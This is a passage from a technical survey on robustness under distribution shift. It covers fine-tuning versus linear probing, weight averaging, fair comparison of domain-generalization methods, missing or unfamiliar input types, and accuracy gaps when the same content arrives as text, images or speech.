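If the features from pretraining are already good, further training can make them worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights of a pretrained network, with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. On average over ten datasets, full fine-tuning scored 2 percentage points higher in-distribution but 7 points lower on shifted data.

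A network with three weights can reproduce the effect. Suppose pretraining produced the feature h = x₁ + x₂ and the correct answer in the new task is also x₁ + x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply h by 1. In the training data for the new task, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing raises the multiplier from 0 to 1, which makes the network correct for every input. Full fine-tuning raises the multiplier and the weight of x₁ together and stops once their product is 1. With small steps, this happens when the multiplier is about 0.79 and the weight of x₁ is about 1.27. The weight of x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is 0 in every training example. The network then fits the training data perfectly but underestimates the contribution of x₂ by 21%.

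Kumar and colleagues recommend training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the small example, the multiplier is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so nothing else changes. On the ten datasets, this order beat full fine-tuning by an average of 1 point in-distribution and 10 points on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues expect the damage mainly when the shift is large and the pretrained features are good, because poor features are not worth preserving.

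WiSE-FT repairs the damage after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced it in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) for models such as CLIP, which can classify images before any fine-tuning. It averages the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model:

θ = (1 − α) θ(original) + α θ(fine-tuned).

Averaging the weights works here because the fine-tuned network started from the original and stayed close enough to it that networks with weights between the two also work. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, WiSE-FT improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose. The result is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run than the original. However, averaging can only preserve robustness that the model gained in pretraining.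 Much of CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of images in its training data, as the experiments with sketches showed.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

New methods usually look good in the papers that introduce them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a fairer test, DomainBed, and found that ordinary training matches the specialized methods on it. DomainBed contains seven datasets with several domains each and gives all methods the same network and the same opportunity for tuning.

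Wiles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion a year later. They compared methods on six image datasets, covering correlated features, rare features, and features with a value, such as a particular hospital or colour, that never appears in training. The last case matters most for a new domain. Pretraining on ImageNet and simple augmentation most consistently performed best. Methods designed for domain generalization, including IRM, were rarely much better than augmentation.

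These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different baselines. In DomainBed, ERM already starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and uses augmentation. Wiles and colleagues treat both as methods to compare with a plain network. Both studies suggest that most of the available gain comes from pretraining and augmentation, and that a special training objective adds little more.

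The averages hide large differences between datasets. Pretraining helped greatly on the four artificial datasets but was not the best choice for unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, where augmentation and training the network to fool a domain classifier did best. For new camera sites in iWildCam, changing the architecture helped most. Randomly changing colours was essential on two of the artificial datasets but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17, which is surprising because its hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Results also depended on which label was being predicted. In one dataset of coloured shapes, every method recognized colours perfectly on unseen shapes, but not shapes in unseen colours. When Wiles and colleagues reduced the amount of training data, simple augmentation lost its advantage but pretraining did not. They see no way to pick the best method from the dataset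 alone.

Tamang and colleagues' survey covers newer methods, but it lists the highest score reported in each method's own paper, without rerunning the methods. Those papers can differ in network, pretraining and tuning, differences that DomainBed was built to remove. A higher score in the survey is therefore no evidence that a newer method would beat ERM under equal conditions.

### Choosing a model without target data

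All of these methods have settings, such as λ in IRM, the penalty in group DRO or α in WiSE-FT, and the best values depend on a domain from which developers have no data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They compare three rules:

- choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains
- leave out one training domain at a time, and choose the settings that do best on the domain left out
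- choose the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain

The coloured digits show how the first rule can go wrong. ERM scored 87.4% in the training domains and IRM 70.8%, so a developer who follows this rule would choose ERM, which scored 17.1% in the test domain. The second rule fails here too. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, so whichever domain is left out, a classifier that uses colour scores higher than one that uses shape, which is right in 75%. IRM could not be tested this way, since it would have only one domain left to train on. Leaving out domains is more informative when there are many of them and the new domain resembles them in the way Piratla describes.

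The third rule uses information developers are not supposed to have, and it can make a complicated method look better than it is. Suppose every setting of two methods has a true accuracy of 70%, but random variation between runs gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 2 points. If each setting is run once, the best of 5 settings will score about 72.3% on average, and the best of 20 about 73.7%. A researcher who tries 5 settings of ERM and 20 of a new method, and reports the best score for each, will on average find an improvement of 1.4 points where none exists.

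Information about the target domain can also enter through the validation data used to choose a model's settings. Kirichenko and colleagues note that methods for protecting rare groups, including Just Train Twice and others that need no group labels in training, still choose their settings using a validation set with many examples from those groups. Wiles and colleagues generally chose models by their accuracy on validation data from the training distribution, but for unseen hospitals and camera sites they used validation data from others that appeared in neither training nor testing. A hospital network with data from six sites could do the same by training on four, choosing settings on the fifth and testing once on the sixth.

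## Missing and unfamiliar types of input

A model may lack a type of input it relies on, or receive a type that was absent from its training. Both are forms of modality shift. For example, a model trained on X-rays, laboratory results and electrocardiograms (ECGs) may be used at a new hospital that lacks one of these inputs, or may have to give an answer before anyone has recorded an ECG. In a factory, a sensor may fail.

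### How models combine several inputs

Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, describe a common design called late fusion, which works in four steps:

1. For each input, a separate network (an encoder) computes a list of features.
2. An additional layer converts every list to the same length.
3. A transformer, which can process any number of such lists, combines them.
4. A final layer turns the result into a prediction.

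If the ECG is missing, a mask excludes it from the third step and the transformer uses only the remaining lists. Many other designs need a value for every input, so software replaces missing values with zeros or an average.

### Why losing an input can be worse than never having it

Suppose a model estimates how far a room's temperature is from its average. The temperature has a variance of 1, and each of two thermometers adds an independent error with a variance of 0.25. If a and b are their readings relative to the average, the best estimate is 4/9 × (a + b), which has a mean squared error of 0.11. With only the first thermometer, the best estimate is 0.8a, which has a mean squared error of 0.20.

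Now the second thermometer fails, and software replaces its reading with the average, so b = 0. The model trained on both thermometers returns 4/9 × a. This gives the remaining reading only 56% of the weight it should have, and the error is 0.36.

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, found the same order in real models. They trained models on text and images together, tested them with both inputs and with text alone, and compared them with models trained only on text. In 26 of 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, the model trained and tested with both inputs did best, the model trained only on text came second, and the model trained on both but tested without images did worst. Removing the images lowered F1 by 4.7 points on average, with losses ranging from 0.1 to 20.3 points. Part of that loss comes from the missing image information. But the losses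 tended to be larger in architectures where text and image features interact closely, which suggests that how the models combined their inputs also mattered.

The researchers looked for signs of this in the weights. For each layer, they found the input directions it responds to most strongly and measured the angle between those directions in the multimodal model and those in the text-only one. In the layers that combine text and images, this angle correlated at 0.91 with the loss from removing images, after adjustment for differences between model families. In the model that lost 20.3 points, the directions had rotated by about 16 degrees in one such layer and by no more than 2 degrees in the final classifier. The correlation does not prove that the rotation causes the loss, since a model that uses images more might well show both.

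Sui and colleagues propose a repair that rotates the directions in one layer part of the way back towards those of the text-only model. They report better predictions without images and largely unchanged accuracy with them. However, the method requires a matching text-only model, and a developer who has one could use that model instead whenever the image is missing.

### Dropping inputs in training and detecting failed sensors

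Developers can also prepare a model for missing inputs by blanking some of them at random during training. If training replaces the second thermometer's reading with the average in half of the examples, the best fixed weights are 0.71 for a and 0.24 for b.

| Model | Error with both thermometers | Error when the second fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with both | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Trained with the second blanked half the time | 0.14 | 0.21 |
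| Trained with the first alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The blanking removes most of the damage but makes the model slightly worse when both thermometers work. A model that also receives a signal that a reading is missing can avoid this compromise by using different weights in the two cases. The mask in late fusion provides this signal.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on nine datasets. In virtual sensing, a model estimates something that is hard to measure, such as the temperature of a racing tyre, from other sensors. The researchers made one sensor at a time fail in ten ways, each at 20 severities. The failures included a constant offset, a slow drift, noise and a reading stuck at one value. They tested six ordinary models and three ways of making a transformer more robust: input dropout (blanking whole sensors during training), adversarial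 training, and pretraining a network to reconstruct faulty signals.

The table converts their averages to a scale on which the ordinary transformer has an error of 1 when all sensors work.

| Model | All sensors working | One faulty sensor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 1.09 | 1.40 | 28% |
| ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 0.77 | 1.63 | 111% |
| Ordinary transformer | 1.00 | 1.72 | 72% |
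| Transformer, input dropout | 1.27 | 1.88 | 48% |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.33 | 1.66 | 25% |
| Transformer, pretraining on faults | 1.20 | 1.53 | 27% |

ModernTCN's error grows the most when a sensor is faulty, but it is still lower than the ordinary transformer's. Input dropout reduces the relative increase, but the error with a faulty sensor is higher than it is without dropout. This makes sense because input dropout prepares the model for blank readings, not wrong ones.

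With input dropout, the error rises by only 3.4%, to about 1.31 on the table's scale, if a fault detector finds the failed sensor and software replaces its readings with their training average. Brandt and colleagues recommend this combination. But when all sensors worked, input dropout raised the error in heart rate estimates from about 6.9 to 12.1 beats per minute. A system whose sensors rarely fail would therefore be less accurate almost all the time. The 3.4% figure also assumes a reliable detector, and the tests did not include several sensors failing together, as they might if they share a cable.

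Every model did worse than always predicting the training average under at least one fault. This often happened at the lowest severity, but that does not mean a tiny measurement error was enough, because a sensor stuck at a nearly normal value loses all its information at any severity.

### Missing channels in medical recordings

In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six fusion models on nine datasets of physiological signals and patient records, such as ECGs, sleep recordings and intensive-care data. They removed either whole channels or stretches of time within a channel, at rates of 20% and 50%. The table gives the AUC averaged over all datasets; an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

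| Model | Complete data | Missing data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShaSpec | 0.799 | 0.787 | 0.012 |
| MIRA | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.022 |
| CLIMB | 0.818 | 0.796 | 0.022 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.028 |
| Maestro | 0.856 | 0.825 | 0.031 |
| FuseMoE | 0.777 | 0.729 | 0.049 |

ShaSpec, which separates features shared across inputs from those specific to each, had the smallest drop in score. But Maestro had the highest score with missing data, so a hospital that chose the model with the smallest drop would have picked a worse one. Losing whole channels did more harm than gaps in time on seven of the nine datasets.

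These losses are probably smaller than those from a sudden failure, because the researchers removed data in training as well as in testing. They also report that mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialized subnetworks, lost the most in 16 of 18 comparisons with missing channels. But Zheng and colleagues put MIRA, which also uses a mixture of experts, in another group, so the comparisons are better evidence about the three models they did include, Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro, than about mixtures of experts in general.

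Reconstructing the missing signal is another possible remedy. The researchers tried it on ECGs, which have 12 channels called leads. They trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible signal remains. Compared with filling the gaps with zeros, reconstruction raised the average AUC by 0.001 to 0.038 when parts of a lead were missing, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were missing.

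The likely reason is that the diffusion model processed each lead separately. It could fill a gap using the rest of the same lead, but if the whole lead was missing, it could only generate a typical heartbeat. Zeros at least show that the lead is missing. The experiment is therefore not evidence against methods that reconstruct one input from the others. In a standard ECG, for example, lead III equals lead II minus lead I, so software can calculate it exactly if the other two are present.

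### Elaborate methods and a simple baseline

More complicated methods do not reliably improve on late fusion with a mask. Rheude and colleagues re-implemented 19 published methods and compared them with this simple baseline on nine datasets, four of them clinical. They used the same encoders for all methods, tuned each method, and ensured that no person's data appeared in both the training and test sets. No method had more than about a 30% probability of beating the baseline by more than 1%. Using only the best single input came close to the baseline, which had a 53% probability of winning by more than 1% and a 41% probability of losing by more than 1%.

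In tests on one clinical dataset of laboratory results, X-rays and ECGs, three methods designed for missing data, including ShaSpec and IMDer, performed about as well as the baseline at every rate of missing inputs. IMDer reconstructs missing inputs by diffusion. In a comparison of computing requirements on the same dataset, it took 203 seconds for each pass through the training data and reached an AUC of 0.617, while the baseline took 14.6 seconds and reached 0.655.

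Scores this close to chance leave little room for methods to differ, so the finding might not hold for tasks in which the inputs are more informative. It also doesn't contradict ShaSpec's good result in *MuteBench*, because that benchmark did not include this baseline. Still, the baseline is worth trying first, with training data in which inputs are missing about as often as they will be in use.

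### Types of input that were absent from training

A mask cannot help with a new type of input, because the model has no encoder for it. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Modality Generalization*, give this problem a formal definition. A developer has labelled examples of K types of input, such as video and text, and wants to classify inputs of another type, such as audio. For each type k, an encoder Φₖ turns an input x into a list of numbers, Φₖ(x), called an embedding. A classifier h learns to predict labels from the embeddings of the K training types. Its prediction for the new type is

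ŷ = h(Φₙ(x)),

where Φₙ is the encoder for the new type. In weak modality generalization, Φₙ has already learned to place its embeddings in the same space as those of the other types. The new type is then new only to the classifier. In strong modality generalization, Φₙ has learned only from unlabelled examples of the new type.

The strong version is much harder because nothing connects the two spaces. In these experiments, the encoder learns to give similar embeddings to two partly masked copies of the same input. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged but can completely change the predictions of h, so training does not favor the rotation that suits h. Transfer could still work if separately trained encoders tend to arrive at similar arrangements, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger encoders do.

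### Shared embedding spaces

ImageBind, one of the models that make the weak version possible, uses images to connect other types of input. It learns from pairs such as a photograph and its caption, or a video frame and the sound recorded with it. Let u be the embedding of a sound, v₁ that of the matching frame, and v₂ to vₘ those of other images. A usual training loss for such pairs is

−ln [ exp(u·v₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·vⱼ/τ) ],

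where u·v measures similarity and the constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The loss falls as the sound moves closer to its own frame than to the others.

The sound of barking thus ends up near pictures of dogs. If depth images of dogs, which record distance instead of colour, also end up near those pictures, the sounds and depth images will be near each other even though no one has paired them. With six types of input, developers need five collections of pairs instead of the 15 required to pair every type with every other. The indirect match is less precise, however, because a sound and a depth image that each lie within 20 degrees of the matching picture can be up to 40 degrees apart.

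A classifier trained on embeddings of pictures can then work on sounds without any labelled sounds. Someone still has to collect the pairs, which is difficult for rare sensors or private medical data. *TextME* (2026) aims to avoid collecting new pairs by using text descriptions to map each type into the shared space. But it starts from encoders that already match each type with text, and training such encoders normally requires pairs too.

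### How well transfer works

Liu and colleagues tested the weak version on three datasets, each time leaving one type out of the classifier's training. The table gives accuracy for ImageBind embeddings with ordinary training (ERM). The constant-answer column is an estimate based on two methods that got nearly the same score in every run, probably because they always predicted the most common class.

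| Dataset | Random guess | Constant answer | New type: text | New type: video or photographs | New type: audio or depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT, 20 classes | 5.0% | about 11% | 39.0% | 51.2% | 33.6% |
| NYUDv2, 23 classes | 4.3% | about 22% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 18.6% |
| VGGSound-S, 310 classes | 0.3% | about 2% | 27.0% | 9.6% | 17.9% |

Most of these scores are far above chance, but on NYUDv2 the classifier did worse on photographs and depth images than if it had always given the same answer. The text in NYUDv2 consists of descriptions made from class names, which may explain why transfer to text was so much easier there. A shared space alone is evidently not enough for good transfer. LanguageBind connects types of input through text instead of images. It matches them better than ImageBind does, but usually led to lower accuracy on the new type.

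Scores were lower in the strong version, although every method still beat random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline on this dataset, because giving the same answer every time scores five times as high.

These comparisons do not include a classifier trained on the new type itself. *Cross-Modal Generalization* (2020) makes that comparison in an easier setting. Its method, CROMA, learns a shared space from pairs, then receives one to ten labelled examples of the new type. In transfers from text to images, images to audio and text to speech, it was competitive with methods trained on thousands of labelled examples of the new type. The pairs can be loose, such as several images and sounds of the same kind of thing, but the paper's guarantee requires an exact one-to-one match between types.

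### Learning a new type without pairs

In *Towards Out-of-Modal Generalization Without Instance-Level Modal Correspondence*, Huang, Niu and colleagues (2025) try to handle a new type of input without being given pairs of matching examples. Unlike modality generalization, their setting allows the model to learn from data of the new type. Suppose a developer has labelled photographs and sound recordings of animals, and a separate collection of unlabelled thermal images, with no record of which thermal images and photographs show the same animal.

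Huang and colleagues' method, COX, first extracts what the familiar types of input and the new one have in common. It uses this shared information to match data across the types, and the matches provide labels for the new data. The model can then use these labels to learn features found only in the new type, such as the pattern of heat on an animal's body. The researchers justify the matching with an argument from information theory and report that COX was effective in several settings.

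Matching without any pairs cannot work in every case. Suppose the thermal images form two equally large and equally varied groups, one of cats and one of dogs, and the photographs do the same. If the data contain no other clue, matching cats with dogs fits them as well as matching cats with cats, and the wrong choice gives every image the wrong label. If 70% of the animals in both collections are cats, the right match can be found from the group sizes, but only by assuming that the proportions are the same in both collections. A few known pairs would identify the right match without that assumption, and the method can use such pairs where they exist.

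## The same content as text, image or speech

Even when a model has an encoder for every type of input and nothing is missing, its answer can depend on the form in which a question arrives. The modality gap measures this effect:

gap = accuracy with text − accuracy with equivalent content in another form.

A positive gap means that the model does better with text. (Some authors use the same term for the distance between text and image embeddings, which is a different quantity.)

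### How images and sounds become tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. For text, software looks up the list for each token. For images and sounds, encoders produce the lists, and another layer usually adjusts their length, much as in late fusion. A vision encoder works on small patches of the image, while a speech encoder works on short stretches of sound and merges neighbouring ones to shorten the sequence. The language model then processes all these lists together.

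The same content can therefore take very different numbers of tokens. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) found that InternVL3-14B, an open model, uses about 1,600 tokens for an image of a question that takes about 160 tokens as text. This design does not ensure that the model gives the same answer to both versions. The model has to learn to do so in training, where images and text often come with different tasks. For example, many training questions about images call for a short answer, while written mathematics problems more often come with a worked solution.

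### Replacing words with pictures

Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, measured the gap by replacing some of the words in a question with pictures. They started from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A question about drawing aces from a pack of cards, for instance, would show pictures in place of "aces" and "cards" and keep the rest of the text. They built the benchmark in these steps:

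1. Gemini 2.0 Flash picks out words and phrases that a picture could replace.
2. An image generator draws each one, and Gemini checks that the picture fits the sentence.
3. Gemini answers the question in text, then again with the chosen words deleted. The question stays only if the first answer is right and the second is wrong.
4. Gemini writes a caption for each picture and answers the question with the captions in place of the pictures. The question stays only if this answer is right too.

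This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures. All 42 models tested did worse with pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and by 19.6 on average. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and the others 25.5. Many of the reasoning models are also newer and more capable in general, but the difference also appears between closely related models. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 points, while its reasoning version lost 10.9. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not reliably reduce the gap.

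Among open models without special reasoning training, ten times as much training compute reduced the gap by only 2.8 points. This figure probably understates the benefit of scale, because weak models score too close to chance to lose many points. InternVL3-1B fell from 50.2% to 28.4%, where guessing would give 25%, so it lost 87% of its advantage over guessing. InternVL3-78B lost more points, falling from 94.3% to 68.5%, but only 37% of its advantage. When Hua and colleagues divided each gap by the model's text score, the result followed compute much more closely (R² rose from 0.25 to 0.81), and ten times the compute reduced the relative gap by about 8 points.

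### What the controls rule out

Pictures make the input longer, which might itself confuse a model. To test this, Hua and colleagues restored the original text and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score for all nine models they tested, so length is not the cause. However, the blank images were all at the start of the question, so the test could not show whether interrupting a sentence with images lowers accuracy.

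A second control addresses that question by replacing each word with an image of the written word in the same position. The table compares this version with the original text and with ordinary pictures. The last column gives the gap after the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5-mini instead of Gemini for steps 3 and 4. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Text | Images of words | Pictures | Gap | Gap, rebuilt benchmark |
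|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning | 88.9% | 87.6% | 78.0% | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 76.1% | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 69.0% | 52.3% | 18.4 | 19.5 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2% | 29.7% | 28.4% | 21.8 | 23.1 |
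| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 40.9 | 44.6 |

For seven of the nine models, showing words as images lowers performance only slightly, and most of the drop comes from using pictures of things instead. The other two, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OV-7B, already fail when they have to read the words from images.

Some pictures are also less clear than the words they replace. In a check with 213 pictures, two people picked the right word from four options 92% and 89% of the time. The wrong options were easy to exclude, which makes the pictures look clearer than they are, although Hua and colleagues call the figures conservative for that reason. Since a question contains an average of four to five pictures, roughly a third of questions may include at least one that a person would misidentify. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 92.6% of the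 questions correctly with pictures, so unanswerable questions are too few to explain an average loss of 19.6 points.

### Does selecting the questions create part of the gap?

Keeping only questions that a model answers correctly in text can create a false gap between its accuracy on text and on pictures. Suppose the model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses the other 20 from four options. It guesses 5 of those correctly, so 85 questions pass. If it then sees those 85 questions with pictures and guesses again where it doesn't know the answer, it gets about 81 right. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 96%, although the pictures made no difference to what it knew. The caption check reduces this effect because the model has to guess correctly twice for a question to pass. Only about one guessed question would then remain, and the false gap would shrink to about 1 point.

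Hua and colleagues left Gemini 2.0 Flash out of their comparison for this reason. Other models are affected only if they tend to get the same questions right for the same accidental reasons. This could happen if several models had memorized the wording of MMLU questions, which have been public for years, because a picture would interrupt that wording.

The other filters also affect the size of the gap. Step 3 removes questions in which the replaced words do not matter, which makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary questions. Step 4 removes pictures that Gemini cannot describe well enough, which makes the gap smaller. In the rebuilt benchmark, the ranking of the nine models stayed the same, but the gap grew for eight of them, and the average increase across all nine was about 2 points. The ranking is thus more reliable than the figure of 19.6, which applies to this set of questions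 and is not an estimate of the usual effect of adding pictures.

The ranking may not hold for other kinds of images either. Hua and colleagues compared their results with those from SEAM, an earlier benchmark that presents chess positions, chemical structures, music and graphs as both text and images. Across the eight models in both studies, the gap between text and image scores on one benchmark was uncorrelated with the gap on the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, lost 14.8 points with images on TokenSwap's questions but gained 4.7 points with them on SEAM.

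### Whole questions as images

A screenshot or a photograph of a page contains the exact words of the text, so there is no doubt about which word a picture stands for. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same material as text and as an image. In one variant, the model first transcribed the image and then received its transcript as a new text question. The table shows the results on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

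| Model | Text | Image | Own transcript of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% |

InternVL3-8B must be able to read the images, because it solves 88% of the problems from its own transcripts. Its low score on images therefore comes mostly from what it does after reading. The model also scores 10 points higher on the transcripts than on the original text, which is more surprising because a transcript cannot contain more information than the original. The most likely reason is that the second prompt led the model to show more of its working. Pixtral-12B's jump from 4% to 55% supports this explanation. A text score is therefore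 not a fixed upper limit, and changing the prompt can alter the measured gap as much as changing the input. For example, adding a written instruction to the image reduced Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 94.9% to 4.5%.

The image scores also depend on how the text looks. Changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Most models kept their accuracy when the researchers halved the resolution, but it fell quickly at lower resolutions.

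Using real documents sometimes removes the gap between text and images, but developers cannot assume that it will. On questions about scientific papers, all five models tested did better with images of the original pages than with the text, and GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because such pages resemble documents in the models' training data, and they found that the same text in an artificial layout gave lower scores. On questions about Wikipedia articles, five of six models did worse with screenshots, by between 6 and 26 points. These losses are substantial, though much smaller than the worst ones on GSM8K.

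### Less reasoning about images

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to shorter reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to text and 32 in response to images, which is too short for a calculation in several steps. They also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type, with GPT-5.2 proposing the categories and people reviewing them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of mistakes with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares of factual and logical errors hardly changed.

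They conclude from these shares that images leave the models' knowledge and logic intact, but the shares cannot establish this. If a model makes 100 mistakes with text and 200 with images, and 40% are factual in both cases, its factual mistakes double from 40 to 80. The transcripts, the difference in length, and the effect of training, which is described below, are better evidence.

Asking models to reason step by step does not remove the problem, which suggests that shorter reasoning is not the whole explanation. Van Sprang and colleagues asked 15 models for step-by-step reasoning on questions presented as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions whose text the model could transcribe perfectly. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms for 90.7% of questions, while the least consistent model did so for 6.6%.

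This measure can reveal changes that the modality gap hides. On MMLU, InternVL3-14B scored 82.9% with text and 83.0% with images, a gap of almost zero. Yet across the whole benchmark, its answers to more than a fifth of the questions changed with the form of the question. A low consistency score also partly reflects weak ability, because a model that guesses will often change its answer.

Step-by-step prompts may well have prevented the most extreme losses. Using such prompts on problems derived from GSM8K, van Sprang and colleagues measured 84.4% with text and 82.1% with images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored only 19.5% and 24.8% in Sun and colleagues' test. Even with these prompts, Phi-4 fell from 76.5% with text to 54.5% with images. Van Sprang and colleagues also found that models with more similar internal representations of matching text and images gave more consistent answers. They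 suggest this similarity as an explanation but have not tested whether increasing it would improve consistency.

The three studies thus support different causes: poor picture recognition in *TokenSwap*, shorter reasoning in Sun et al., and separate internal representations in van Sprang et al. These causes can coexist, but they need different remedies. Better recognition would help a model that mistakes a picture of an ace for a king, but a model that reads a problem correctly and answers without calculating needs to reason.

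The disagreement about fonts is more direct. Van Sprang and colleagues compared three fonts, one of them cursive, and found differences of no more than 2 points for most models. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier study measured consistency while theirs measured accuracy, but the earlier study also compared accuracy. A better explanation is that van Sprang and colleagues checked that their fonts were legible and excluded questions that a model had misread, while Sun and colleagues used a more extreme handwriting font and counted misread questions as failures. Fonts seem to matter mainly when they prevent a model from reading the text. *TokenSwap* did not compare fonts.

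### Speech and text

The largest published gaps between speech and text come from comparisons of different models. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA; Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 voice systems on 2,931 questions converted to speech from five text benchmarks. The best voice system that answered directly scored 11.3% on average, compared with 54.0% for the best text model. In competition mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-realtime scored 6.1% from speech, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5 from text.

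Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison cannot isolate the effect of speech. GPT-5 can reason before it answers, while a voice system has to start talking almost at once and cannot take back what it has said. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which text model is used. In their tests GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, scored 16.5% on average and 10.4% in mathematics, not far above GPT-realtime.

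Lin and colleagues also built a system that transcribes the question, has GPT-5 solve it, and uses another model to put the solution into spoken form. It reached 59.1% in mathematics, still 15.7 points below GPT-5 with text, and they attribute most of this loss to the spoken summary.

Voice agents released since then show a similar pattern. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested them on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. Three commercial voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions. With clear speech, they came close to text models without reasoning. Accents alone made xAI's agent complete 38% fewer tasks but hardly affected Google's, so an average over systems would poorly predict how well a particular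 agent works for callers with an unfamiliar accent.

#### The same model with both inputs

To rule out differences between models, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave both speech and text to each of four open models. All four did worse with speech. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.2% with speech and 73.5% with text on a spoken version of MMLU, and 59.9% with speech and 72.7% with text on a set of reasoning tasks. Transcribing the speech first raised the reasoning score to 67.4% but lowered the MMLU score to 59.2%, so transcription is not a dependable remedy.

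In two of the models, speech and text had similar representations in the middle layers, but the later layers still favoured different answers, so making the representations more similar may not be enough. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) also reports that closer alignment does not always improve results, partly because text leaves out the sound of a voice, and some answers depend on stress, intonation or emotion. On a test that includes such questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text, though differences in answer format contributed to the gap.

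Most of the loss on the reasoning tasks comes from one of them, in which each person claims that another tells the truth or lies, and the model has to work out whether the last person is truthful. Guessing would score about 50%. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that merging neighbouring stretches of sound blurs the link between each person and what that person said. The researchers tried a prompt that tells the model to list the people, write down each claim and then reason step by step.

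| Model and input | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to list people and claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, text | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, speech | 52.8% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4, text | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| Phi-4, speech | 50.8% | 75.2% |

The prompt clearly helps with speech, but this does not prove that blurred names were the problem. With the ordinary prompt, Phi-4 worked through the text questions in full but answered almost all the spoken ones without written reasoning. Sun and colleagues found the same behaviour with images, and it could explain much of Phi-4's loss. In a breakdown for Qwen2.5-Omni, listing the people raised accuracy by 10.4 points and ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it by 7.6, a difference of only seven questions out of 250. Similar structured prompts for the other three tasks helped text more than speech, so Qwen2.5-Omni's overall gap between text and speech grew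 from 7.1 to 15.9 points even though its speech score improved.

These experiments used synthetic speech that reads out written questions. Real speakers hesitate and phrase things differently, and *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) shows that this can lower accuracy even if the transcript is perfect. Casual spoken wording increased the average prompt from 170 to 210 tokens and lowered accuracy. Adding just filler words such as "um" to a clean prompt also lowered accuracy, but deleting them from the casual version did not restore it.

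### Training on both forms

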